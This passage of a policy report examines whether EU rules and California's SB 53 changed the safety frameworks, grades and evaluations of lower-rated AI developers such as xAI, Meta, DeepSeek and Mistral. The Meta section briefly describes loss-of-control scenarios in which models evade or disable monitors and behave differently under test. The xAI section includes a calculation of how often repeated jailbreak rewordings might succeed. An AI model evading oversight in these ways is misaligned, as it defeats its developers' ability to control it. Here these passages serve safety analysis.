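| Lowest score among the four | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Measured this way, the low scores rose and then fell back, and their average ended almost exactly where it started over a year in which two major laws took effect. Meta and Z.ai each gained 0.26 points and DeepSeek gained 0.10, but xAI lost 0.58, which cancelled out nearly all of those gains. Depending on the baseline, the low scores either fell or barely changed, and the gap between them and the leaders widened either way.

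The European duties began between Summer and Winter 2025, but the pattern of score changes doesn't suggest that they caused the rise over that period. Nearly all of the rise came from DeepSeek (up 0.65) and Z.ai (up 0.50), neither of which has signed the Code of Practice. Meta and xAI, the only two of the four companies that the EU rules clearly cover, hardly changed (up 0.04 and down 0.06).

A change in method better explains why DeepSeek's score nearly tripled. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute began giving its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. It later reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Most of these rules predate the Summer 2025 edition, so the score could have risen because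 reviewers learned more about Chinese regulation, even if DeepSeek did nothing new.

### SaferAI and the Stanford index

SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks also don't show the lowest scores rising, though they cover a shorter period. Meta's framework scored 22% in July 2025 and 21% in December, while xAI's scored 18% and then 16%. xAI had published a new framework in August, just after the European duties began, but it scored no higher than the old one. Because people assign the scores, a difference of one or two points is too small to count as a decline. Both rounds also came before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show its effect.

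Scores changed much more in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Meta fell from 60 points out of 100 in May 2024 to 31 in December 2025, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The law is not a good explanation for these drops either, given the later edition's new indicators and the age of the models it scored. The 2025 scores are more useful as a baseline for future comparisons: 14 for xAI, 18 for Mistral, 26 for Alibaba, 31 for Meta and 32 for DeepSeek.

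### Where each company gained and lost

FLI's index covers far more than the laws do, so its overall score is an imprecise measure of their effect. The grades for its six domains give a better idea of what changed. Each cell in this table shows the Winter 2025 grade, then the Summer 2026 grade. Mistral has only Summer 2026 grades.

| Domain | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
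|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D → D+ | D+ → F | D → F | D → D- | D → F | F |
| Current harms | D+ → D- | D → C- | D+ → C- | F → F | D+ → D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ → C- | D- → D- | F → D- | D+ → D | F → F | F |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D → D+ | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F | D → F | F |
| Information sharing | D- → D+ | C- → D | D+ → D | C → D | C- → D- | D- |

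These letters are only a rough guide to the domain scores. FLI publishes exact numbers only for the overall score, and it appears to round domain scores down to the nearest letter. For example, xAI's six letters in Winter 2025 convert to an average of 0.88, although its overall score was 1.17. An F can therefore represent any score from 0 to just under 0.7, so a company could improve substantially and still get an F. A tiny drop, such as from 1.31 to 1.29, could also lower a company's letter grade.

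Risk assessment and safety frameworks are the domains closest to what the laws require. Only Meta improved in both. xAI's grades fell one step in both, and Mistral got an F in both. In risk assessment, all three Chinese companies dropped to an F.

Part of that drop may have occurred because the domain covers evaluations of a company's current flagship model, so earlier tests stop counting once the company releases a new one. Between the two editions, DeepSeek's flagship changed from R1 to V3.2, Z.ai's from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5, and Alibaba's from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.5. A company that published some test results for the old model and none for the new one would lose most of its grade. Outsiders could then learn less about its models, but the lower grade wouldn't prove that the company had tested less.

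Alibaba Cloud's rise from an F to a D- for safety frameworks may not reflect the effect of a law, because the company had still not published a framework. According to FLI, reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai slightly higher grades because they have dedicated safety teams. Reviewers also gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

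Z.ai's and Alibaba's gains in current harms are also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Scores in the current harms domain rest largely on public benchmarks, and FLI's reviewers singled out Alibaba's results as better than they had expected. The gains softened the fall in both companies' overall scores, so both did worse across the other five domains combined than their overall scores suggest.

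### Lower grades for the same evidence

FLI's governance domain contains several cases where the evidence stayed the same, and these are the best test of whether a changed grade means the company changed.

Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. FLI scores the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 by checking 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. The fourth covers the company's legal structure.

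The governance grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI fell from D to F between the two editions, and Alibaba's fell from D+ to D-, even though their scores for the quality of their whistleblowing policies didn't change. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.0, Alibaba 0.5 and xAI 1.0. FLI found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai in either edition, and no reports of retaliation. The only case on Alibaba's record was the same one from 2021. The only notable new fact in the four companies' entries was that SpaceX had acquired xAI in February 2026, which might explain xAI's lower grade but can't explain the other three.

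So FLI's marking probably became stricter. The new grades may well be more accurate, since FLI's scale defines an F as governance that is "absent or nominal", which fairly describes what FLI found at DeepSeek in both editions. But correcting an earlier grade doesn't show that the company's behaviour changed.

The letter grades cover ranges of scores, so they give only upper and lower limits on the effect. DeepSeek's governance score fell from between 1.0 and 1.3 to below 0.7, a loss of 0.3 to 1.3 points, which lowered its overall score by 0.05 to 0.22. The same range applies to Z.ai. DeepSeek's overall score fell by 0.55, so stricter marking in governance can explain less than half of the decline. Z.ai's overall score fell by only 0.24, and the governance grade could account for nearly all of that.

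Information sharing shows a similar pattern. On seven of the ten indicators, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded the same facts for DeepSeek and Alibaba in Summer 2026 as in Winter 2025. For instance, neither company had published its system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot), signed the Code of Practice or answered the survey. Yet DeepSeek's grade fell from C- to D-, and Alibaba's from D+ to D. The other three indicators cover incident reporting, how openly leaders discuss extreme risks, and the company's stance on regulation. New evidence on those might justify a lower grade, but they also leave the most room for judgement.

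### A small panel with unpublished disagreements

A change of reviewers is one possible reason for stricter marking. The Winter 2025 panel had eight experts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, left before the Summer 2026 edition, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. Six of the seven Summer 2026 reviewers had therefore graded the previous edition, but turnover within a single domain could have been greater. FLI doesn't disclose which reviewers grade which domains, and in Winter 2025 a domain score needed grades from as few as three people.

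With so few grades, one reviewer can change a score substantially. FLI reports that reviewers disagreed about how to grade the governance of companies that disclose almost nothing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

Suppose that three people grade such a company. Two give it an F, and the third is impressed by the clean record and gives it a C+, which is worth 2.3 points. The domain score is then:

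(0 + 0 + 2.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

That is a D-. Replacing the third reviewer with someone who would also give an F would lower the domain score to zero and reduce the company's overall score by about 0.13, without any reviewer changing their mind. That drop is larger than Alibaba's decline between the two editions.

Without the individual grades, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, so changes as small as Alibaba's 0.11 are best treated as no change. The falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss because they span several domains. FLI could resolve much of the uncertainty by asking its current panel to regrade a few of the Winter 2025 evidence sheets. If the panel gave the same evidence lower grades, the difference would show how much stricter the grading had become.

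### Meta answered the survey and xAI stopped

Of the two companies that probably fall under SB 53, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. FLI highlighted these changes as one of its main findings. In Winter 2025, xAI answered FLI's company survey and Meta did not. In Summer 2026, Meta answered, and xAI did not respond for the first time since the index began.

| | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 |
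|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How far the company had carried out its framework, as recorded by FLI | Unclear | Substantially | Substantially | In progress |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy (0 to 10) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Governance grade | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information-sharing grade | D- | D+ | C | D |

The second row gives the strongest reason to doubt that these scores measure conduct. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded that xAI had substantially implemented its safety framework, citing xAI's own survey response. Half a year later, xAI did not respond to the survey, and FLI changed the entry to "in progress". The change probably reflects the missing response rather than a cut in xAI's safeguards. Meta's entry improved in the first edition for which Meta completed the survey.

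Meta's whistleblowing score more than doubled, mostly because it rose from 0 to 8 on questions about AI safety, such as whether the policy protects employees who report violations of the safety framework. Meta's survey response was a new source of evidence, and part of what it described was unfinished. FLI notes that Meta was still developing further procedures for reporting AI-related risks. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports of this kind, so the law may have had some influence. But we can't tell from the score whether Meta wrote the policy in 2026 or disclosed an older one that year.

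How much of Meta's rise depends on the survey? Converting the letters in the domain table to points gives a rough answer. Meta gained about 0.3 points in risk assessment, 0.4 in safety frameworks, 0.3 in governance and 0.6 in information sharing, and it lost 0.6 in current harms. So a little over half of the gains came from governance and information sharing, the domains where answering the survey helps most. The gains in risk assessment and safety frameworks were worth about 0.12 points of the overall score:

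(0.3 + 0.4) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.12

This part of Meta's improvement is the most relevant to the laws. It is small, but it is based on new documents, including a longer framework that Meta published in April 2026.

By the same calculation, xAI lost 0.3 points each in risk assessment and safety frameworks, and one point each in governance and information sharing. More than three quarters of its measured decline therefore came from the last two domains, which have little to do with testing models or setting limits on them.

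xAI's failure to answer the survey can't by itself explain a decline that large. When FLI scored xAI's whistleblowing policy for Summer 2026, it reused the company's answers from the previous survey, so the missing response didn't lower that score. The survey is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, and xAI went from the best possible mark to the worst on this one, it would lose 0.43 points in the domain and 0.07 overall. Its actual loss in the domain was at least 0.7 points. Reviewers also complained that xAI was “largely silent on most policy questions” and that its conduct didn't match what Musk said about AI risk. They could have made both complaints a year earlier, so the complaints may also reflect stricter marking.

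### The xAI framework that the panel did not receive

FLI's evidence on the quality of xAI's safety framework came from an outdated version. xAI published a new framework at the end of December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, but FLI's evidence sheets for this domain list the version of 20 August 2025 as xAI's latest. The same sheets include April 2026 versions for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. FLI gave the sheets to its whole panel as the basis for grading, though a reviewer might have known about the December framework anyway.

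xAI's D for safety frameworks is therefore no verdict on the document it published for SB 53. For the purposes of this domain, the panel graded xAI as if the law had produced nothing.

The oversight also creates another case of the same evidence earning different grades. The panel gave xAI's August framework, the company's newest when FLI prepared the Winter 2025 edition, a D+ in that edition and a D half a year later. Because grades are rounded, the underlying difference could be tiny. The panel didn't mark down every old document, since OpenAI's framework, unchanged since April 2025, got a C+ both times.

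Would the newer document have saved xAI's score? If it had earned the same C- as Meta's, xAI's framework score would have risen by about 0.7 points and its overall score by 0.12, from 0.65 to 0.77. That would have turned its failing grade into a D- but left it behind Alibaba Cloud. To cancel the whole decline, the framework score would have had to rise by six times the overall loss:

6 × 0.52 ≈ 3.1 points

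A framework that starts at a D would need a grade above an A to do that. The missing document matters a great deal for judging whether SB 53 improved xAI's framework, but much less for xAI's place in the ranking.

### New indicators and rising expectations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next, but each change makes the scores slightly less comparable. For Winter 2025, FLI removed two tests of how well models resist attacks, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. For Summer 2026, it added two indicators under current harms, on how a company responds to serious incidents and how it manages military use of its models.

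The two new indicators could do noticeable damage to a grade. If a company at the bottom of the D+ range kept its average on the seven old indicators and failed both new ones, equal weighting would give:

(7 × 1.3 + 2 × 0) ÷ 9 ≈ 1.0

Meta fell from D+ to D- in current harms, a drop of 0.3 points in the domain and 0.05 overall. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against the company over children's safety, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Meta's improvement would look larger if FLI had left current harms out.

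Expectations may also have risen. FLI tells its reviewers to use absolute standards, so in theory the same practices should earn the same grade every year. But for existential safety, FLI also expects a company's strategy to become more sophisticated as the company's ambitions grow and its predicted date for human-level AI approaches. An unchanged plan that seemed adequate for the models of 2025 can therefore deserve a lower grade in 2026. This is reasonable for a safety rating, because a company that doesn't improve its safety practices as its models become more dangerous leaves the public less safe. It also makes the effect of a law harder to measure, because a company's score could fall even if the law made it more careful.

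The top three companies' scores provide a partial check on whether reviewers simply became more demanding of everyone. That should have lowered these scores too, but their average fell by only 0.04. Either these companies improved about as fast as expectations rose, or the stricter marking mainly affected companies that disclose little. The governance grades suggest the second explanation.

### The laws inside the score

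Using FLI's index to evaluate the laws is also partly circular, because companies earn credit for signing the EU's Code of Practice. This doesn't affect the change between the last two editions, because the Winter 2025 edition already counted signatures and none of the five companies changed its position afterwards. It can distort a comparison with Summer 2025, when FLI didn't yet count them, but only slightly, since Mistral has signed the whole Code and still came last.

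A less obvious kind of circularity may matter more, and it makes the laws look less effective. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began printing the relevant parts of the Code next to the evidence on each company. In Summer 2026, it added the matching provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Reviewers grading xAI's August framework could therefore see in the same table what a framework should contain, including who decides on deployment and who audits compliance. The sheet recorded that xAI's framework named nobody for either task.

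Reviewers don't have to grade against these provisions, but people who have just read a list of requirements tend to notice what is missing. A new law could therefore lower the score of a company that hasn't changed. It could also hide a modest improvement, if a company began meeting two of ten requirements and reviewers now noticed the other eight.

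## Did the lowest-rated developers publish safety frameworks, and what did new versions add?

Of the six lowest-rated developers, only Meta and xAI published safety frameworks. Both had a document online before any of the laws applied, though xAI's was a draft. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had found no published framework at Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Meta and xAI both rewrote their frameworks, and some of the changes matter.

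### Publication dates

AGORA's archive dates Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) to 3 February 2025, which is probably when the original version came out. FLI dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025. Of the versions FLI lists for Meta, this was the latest when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) carries the date 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline, and a second copy carries the date 20 February. The draft applied only to future models “not currently in development”, so it put no limits on any model that xAI was offering or building at the time. xAI planned to update it within three months but took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the European duties began.

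The next two versions also appeared close to dates set by law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is from 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start imposing fines.

| Developer | Before the EU duties (2 August 2025) | Between the EU duties and SB 53 | After SB 53 took effect (1 January 2026) |
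|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | First version, February 2025; version 1.1, July 2025 | No new version | Version 2, 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Draft, 10 and 20 February 2025 | 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Mistral | None | None | None found by 3 June 2026 |
| Z.ai | None | None | None found by 3 June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None | None found by 3 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None found by 3 June 2026 |

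FLI's record would not include a framework that one of the last four companies published after 3 June.

### xAI's four versions

This table follows the main subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover through all four of xAI's versions.

| Subject | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | None cited | None cited | NIST, ISO and Frontier Model Forum | NIST and ISO |
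| Thresholds | Placeholders with example figures | Two numeric limits | Same two limits | No numbers |
| Mitigations | Refusal training, filters and other options | Safety training, system prompts and filters; a list of blocked steps towards biological and chemical weapons | Same | Same three safeguards; no list of blocked steps; more on cyberattacks |
| Release decisions | Safeguards adequate only within the thresholds, with possible exceptions | Benefits may outweigh a benchmark's risks | Same, plus a review of test results and mitigations | Release only if risks are “acceptable” |
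| Internal use | Safeguards before broad internal deployment | No review | Review before extensive rollout | No explicit review |
| Outside parties | External red teams will test the safeguards | Named partners; outside tests of hacking ability | Same | No named partners |
| Governance | Plans to name “risk owners” | Risk owners | Risk owners also carry out audits | Legal and compliance reviews instead of audits |
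| Security of model weights | Intends to stop non-state thieves | Reports having done so | Adds encryption, access controls and monitoring | Adds a NIST security standard and a goal that covers insiders and states |
| Incident response | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement | Same, plus monitoring for incidents | Will send authorities the reports that the law requires |

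xAI's February draft included some example limits that its chatbot Grok would have struggled to meet, and xAI planned to set the real ones later. One example was a maximum score of 15% on a test of practical laboratory work with viruses, on which the best models of the time scored 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Another was a maximum of 65% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge, on which the older model GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. In August, xAI kept most of the tests but set no limits for them.

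xAI adopted one limit on dangerous answers and another on dishonesty. To be released, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

A limit of 1 in 20 could also leave a persistent attacker with good odds. If every rewording of a refused question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one success in 14 tries would be:

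1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI might ban the account before one succeeds. Still, an average over a fixed list of questions is weak evidence of whether someone who keeps trying will succeed.

The limit on dishonesty is much looser. xAI accepts any dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

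xAI also weakened its emergency plan between February and August, mostly by replacing "would" with "may". In the draft, it would have notified law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, and it would have shut a system down if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely. Since August, it "may" shut the system down in that case. So even if xAI itself concluded that Grok was making a catastrophe materially more likely, its framework would not commit it to switching Grok off. Neither of the later versions restored the commitment.

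FLI's reviewers, who graded the August version, credited xAI with some useful work on how an attack might unfold. But they complained that xAI had given nobody defined authority over release decisions and that no internal or external body provided advice, audits or oversight. They thought this made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The text supports this criticism, because xAI reserved the right to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk a benchmark had revealed, without naming anyone to make that judgement.

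#### December 2025: a version for SB 53

xAI stated near the top of the December version that it complied with SB 53, but most of the text below came straight from August. In the description of one biology test, a footnote and a page number from the August layout are stranded in the middle of a sentence. xAI also repeated, word for word, that outside assessments had found its "current models" less capable at hacking than a human professional. It did not indicate whether anyone had repeated those assessments in the four months since.

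In August, xAI had defined catastrophes by focusing on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted SB 53's definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Although the new definition covers smaller events, it would not change any decision based on a test result, because neither of xAI's numeric limits depends on the size of a catastrophe.

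Some of the additions are substantive. xAI listed encryption of model weights, access controls based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. It also promised that, before using a model extensively in-house, it would review dangers such as the model evading oversight. This is one of the ten subjects SB 53 requires developers to address. The February draft had covered internal deployment, but the August version dropped it. xAI made the new promise in a single sentence, without naming a test, a reviewer or a result that would stop the rollout.

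The new audits have a more basic weakness because xAI assigned them to its "risk owners", who are also responsible for reducing the risks. People who audit their own work can catch an oversight, but they are unlikely to expose their own negligence.

#### June 2026: European vocabulary without the numbers

xAI rewrote the framework much more thoroughly in June 2026, this time with the terms and risk categories of the EU's Code of Practice. xAI now covers four dangers by name: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is new. xAI also promised a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

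xAI's framework changed substantially on cyberattacks. In the August and December 2025 versions, xAI relied on training Grok to refuse criminal requests, saying its models were weaker than a professional hacker. In June it acknowledged that frontier models can already give meaningful help with finding targets, writing exploits and running an attack. It now lists filters, monitoring of live use, hacking tests, and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

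But xAI removed both numeric limits and the names of all the benchmarks. In their place, it promises to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and to review the "risk tiers" for each danger, but it never defines those tiers. Anthropic's compliance framework uses very similar language, according to FLI's summary, but defines its tiers. xAI also dropped the passage that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad test result, so the new rule sounds firmer than the old one, but in practice no outsider could show that xAI had broken it.

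The change is odd for a document modelled on the Code, which calls for signatories to provide clear and measurable thresholds. xAI may have given them to the AI Office in a confidential version. That would help European regulators, but it might not satisfy California law, which requires large developers to describe their thresholds in the public framework.

xAI also narrowed the trigger for its strongest safeguards against weapons. In 2025, they applied to requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of mass violence. They now apply to requests that demonstrate an intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction, and a competent terrorist would try to hide that intent. xAI may still block such requests in practice, since it continues to filter dangerous topics, but it has removed the detailed list of steps it would block, such as getting around controls on the supply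 of biological materials.

Unlike the December version, the June version contains no explicit review of internal use and no whistleblower protections. SB 53's whistleblower duties apply whether or not xAI repeats them, so its employees haven't lost any legal rights. But SB 53 also requires a company to follow its published framework, and xAI's now contains fewer commitments that anyone could enforce. xAI also removed the sentence about complying with SB 53. It doesn't explain these cuts in the document, although the statute requires a published justification for material changes. xAI may have published one separately.

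### Meta's second version

Meta called version 2 "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is fair on the whole. The new framework is more specific about what Meta will test, who decides and what it will publish, but it is weaker on what happens to a very dangerous model.

| Subject | Version 1.1 (July 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Adds loss of control | Stronger |
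| Thresholds for high risk | “Significant uplift” to an attack, with no numbers | Could “substantially contribute”; some numeric triggers | Clearer |
| Action at critical risk | “Stop development” | “Develop with Mitigations” | Weaker default |
| Action at high risk | “Do not release” | “Deploy with mitigations” | Mostly wording |
| Decision-maker | An unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer |
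| Access to model weights at critical risk | A small number of experts | “Heightened access controls” | Vaguer |
| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities “as appropriate” | Stronger |
| Reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Stronger |

#### Loss of control

Version 1.1 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. For the law's first three months, Meta's latest framework on FLI's list therefore did not cover this risk. This would be a legal problem only if Meta already counted as a large frontier developer.

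Meta added the risk of a runaway AI to its framework in April. It identified two means of control that would have to fail first, its ability to judge a model's safety before release and its ability to monitor the model in use. It did not try to predict how a runaway AI might cause a disaster.

The first could fail if AI research sped up so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if a model behaved differently in tests than in real use. The second could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to hide its behaviour from them. Meta therefore plans to look for the abilities that would make these failures possible, such as recognizing a test or doing an AI researcher's work without help.

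This approach is sensible because Meta can test for such abilities today, whereas nobody can realistically test an AI takeover. According to FLI, Meta gives a model that reaches a first checkpoint harder and more realistic tests, and also considers how inclined the model is to misbehave. The safeguards are much less developed than the tests. Many are plans, such as to expand the systems that detect dangerous behaviour and to prepare safety arguments before models become more capable.

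#### Hacking and biological weapons

In version 1.1, Meta argued that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive numbers, but the second version includes several. The clearest is for hacking, where Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and won't deploy it until it has completed a harder set of tests.

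This tripwire is quite sensitive. If all the challenges were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded in just 13% of its attempts would reach it:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

To keep the high-risk rating, the model has to succeed reliably at realistic attacks. Meta's examples include breaking into a corporate network without setting off any alarms, and exploiting a critical flaw in popular software. These thresholds are high, but outsiders could at least understand what reaching them means.

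Meta's example of a safety requirement for biological weapons is less reassuring. Before external release, a model above the moderate risk level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still meet Meta's example. Meta may require a higher percentage of safe answers from more capable models. xAI's former limit of 5% looks far stricter, but the companies used different questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

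Meta doesn't publish the level of biological or chemical ability at which a model becomes high-risk. FLI's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of possible attacks but judged its framework inadequate on chemical and biological dangers. They also criticized Meta for undisclosed thresholds and for a narrow view of which risks count. The criticism of narrowness probably refers to Meta's requirement that a danger be plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or irreversible. This excludes a slow catastrophe that people could partly repair, though Meta says it handles such dangers through other internal processes.

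Meta did fix a flaw in one of these criteria. Under version 1.1, an outcome counted as new only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools. Once a competitor had released a model that helped people make a weapon, Meta could have argued that its own equally dangerous model added nothing new. Under version 2, Meta compares the danger with that in a world without general-purpose AI, so competitors' releases no longer lower its standard.

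#### From "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

FLI's reviewers concluded that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause. The new version of Meta's framework changed the heading for critical risk from “Stop development” to “Develop with Mitigations”. In the old version, Meta promised to pause work on a model at that risk level while it investigated.

The practical difference is smaller than the headings suggest. Under version 1.1's pause, Meta could resume development once it had found adequate safeguards. If it found another obstacle between the model and a catastrophe, it could also update its framework, reassess the model and possibly lower its rating. In version 2, Meta still promises to continue development only if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. A model also now counts as critical if merely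 continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to an attack, whereas under version 1.1 the model itself had to enable an attack that would otherwise be impossible.

Even so, the reviewers have a point. Under version 1.1, Meta would stop work first and then look for a way to continue. Version 2 assumes that work will continue if certain conditions are met, and a company competing with other developers will be tempted to decide that it has met them. The summary table in version 2 also allows development if catastrophic risks are “within acceptable levels”, which is vaguer than the main text's promise of moderate risk or lower.

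Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer both oversees evaluation and mitigation and approves deployment, with support from the Director of Alignment and Risk. Outsiders now know whom to hold responsible, which is an improvement. But FLI found no internal or external audit function in the framework and no stated power for Meta's board to block a release. The framework also says little about incidents. In two sentences, Meta describes its response programme as comprehensive and promises to report critical incidents “as appropriate”.

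### Mistral's missing framework

Almost 16 months after the Seoul deadline, FLI still couldn't find the safety framework that Mistral had promised. The company had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Without a published framework, outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has set those thresholds or where they lie.

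Mistral broke its promise to publish a framework, but it is much less clear whether it also broke the law. As a signatory to the Code of Practice, it would send its framework to the AI Office and would not normally have to publish it. The public record fits several explanations. Mistral may have filed a framework, good or poor, or it may have ignored the duty to file one. It also may not have released a new model that counts as posing systemic risk since August 2025, in which case it may not have owed the AI Office a framework yet.

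California's SB 53 probably doesn't apply to Mistral, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations. xAI also signed the Code's safety chapter and published a framework written in the Code's terms, which shows that a signatory can publish one without revealing too much. But SB 53 probably required xAI to publish a framework anyway. The AI Office could show which explanation is right by disclosing which signatories have submitted frameworks, even if it kept the contents confidential.

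In this comparison, Mistral should count as not having published a framework, and its compliance with European law as unknown. Treating its silence as a violation could make the European rules look less effective than they are. Its signature should not be taken as evidence of a framework that nobody has seen, either.

### The Chinese developers' shared commitments

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all signed AI safety commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The signatories promise to put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialized teams, define realistic risk baselines, and manage risks throughout the development and use of their systems. Other commitments cover penetration testing, encryption and detecting training data that someone has tampered with to corrupt a model.

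FLI's reviewers gave these commitments little weight, partly because every signatory accepts the same text. That text can't show how DeepSeek's approach differs from Alibaba's, or which tests either company runs on a particular model.

The commitments also focus mainly on ordinary reliability and security. They include evaluating how well models work in areas like education, healthcare, finance and law. The closest they come to addressing catastrophic misuse is a promise to strengthen the assessment of abuse “in frontier fields”. FLI found nothing in them on turning a risk baseline into measurable thresholds, so a company could keep every promise and still have no rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. FLI also found nothing on audits or an oversight body.

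Chinese regulation doesn't fill this gap. Shanghai and Shenzhen have local rules on assessing high-risk AI, but according to FLI they don't apply to Z.ai, which is in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are in Zhejiang province. A national risk-management standard mentions misuse for weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The companies could be following it without publishing anything.

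Of the three companies, only Z.ai broke a Seoul promise to publish a framework. But neither SB 53 nor the European duties for systemic-risk models clearly cover any of the three, so not publishing a framework is not in itself evidence that they broke either law.

### Would the new texts change a decision?

A new version makes a substantive change if it would lead the company to treat the same model differently. Suppose Meta built a model that solved 80% of the simple hacking challenges in one category within ten attempts. Under version 1.1, Meta would have assessed the danger case by case, with no score that required further testing. Under version 2, if Meta follows its framework, it would not deploy the model until it had completed the harder tests. The section on loss of control is also a substantive change, because Meta now has to look for abilities that its old framework didn't mention.

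Suppose xAI had built a model that answered 8% of the restricted biology and chemistry questions. The model would have exceeded the limit in both the August and December versions, and xAI would have had to argue that the benefits outweighed the risk before releasing it. The December version, which xAI presented as complying with SB 53, would therefore not have changed this decision. Its main practical addition was the review of internal use, which xAI removed six months later.

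Under the June version, nobody outside xAI can tell whether 8% is acceptable. The framework now covers more dangers and treats cyberattacks more seriously, which could affect how xAI tests Grok. But xAI's public commitments on biological weapons, the danger for which it once had a clear limit, are weaker than they were before SB 53 took effect.

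## Did they run dangerous-capability evaluations and report the results?

Meta and xAI ran dangerous-capability evaluations and reported the results. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no such evaluations for the flagship models of the other four, apart from a hacking score that Z.ai published as a sign of quality. Meta's reporting improved greatly between 2025 and 2026. xAI's reporting grew longer, but xAI published some of it after release, and its latest model cards omit dangers listed in its framework.

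### Models from before the laws

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It wrote in the model card that it had tested whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks. It concluded that they did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It gave no scores for either danger, so nobody outside Meta could check its conclusions.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 had scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge but none for dangerous capabilities. Mistral did much the same when it announced Medium 3 that May. DeepSeek added a safety assessment when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September, but it mostly concerned harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

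xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but had not published the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. It turned out that Grok 4 had scored well above human experts on a test of practical virology.

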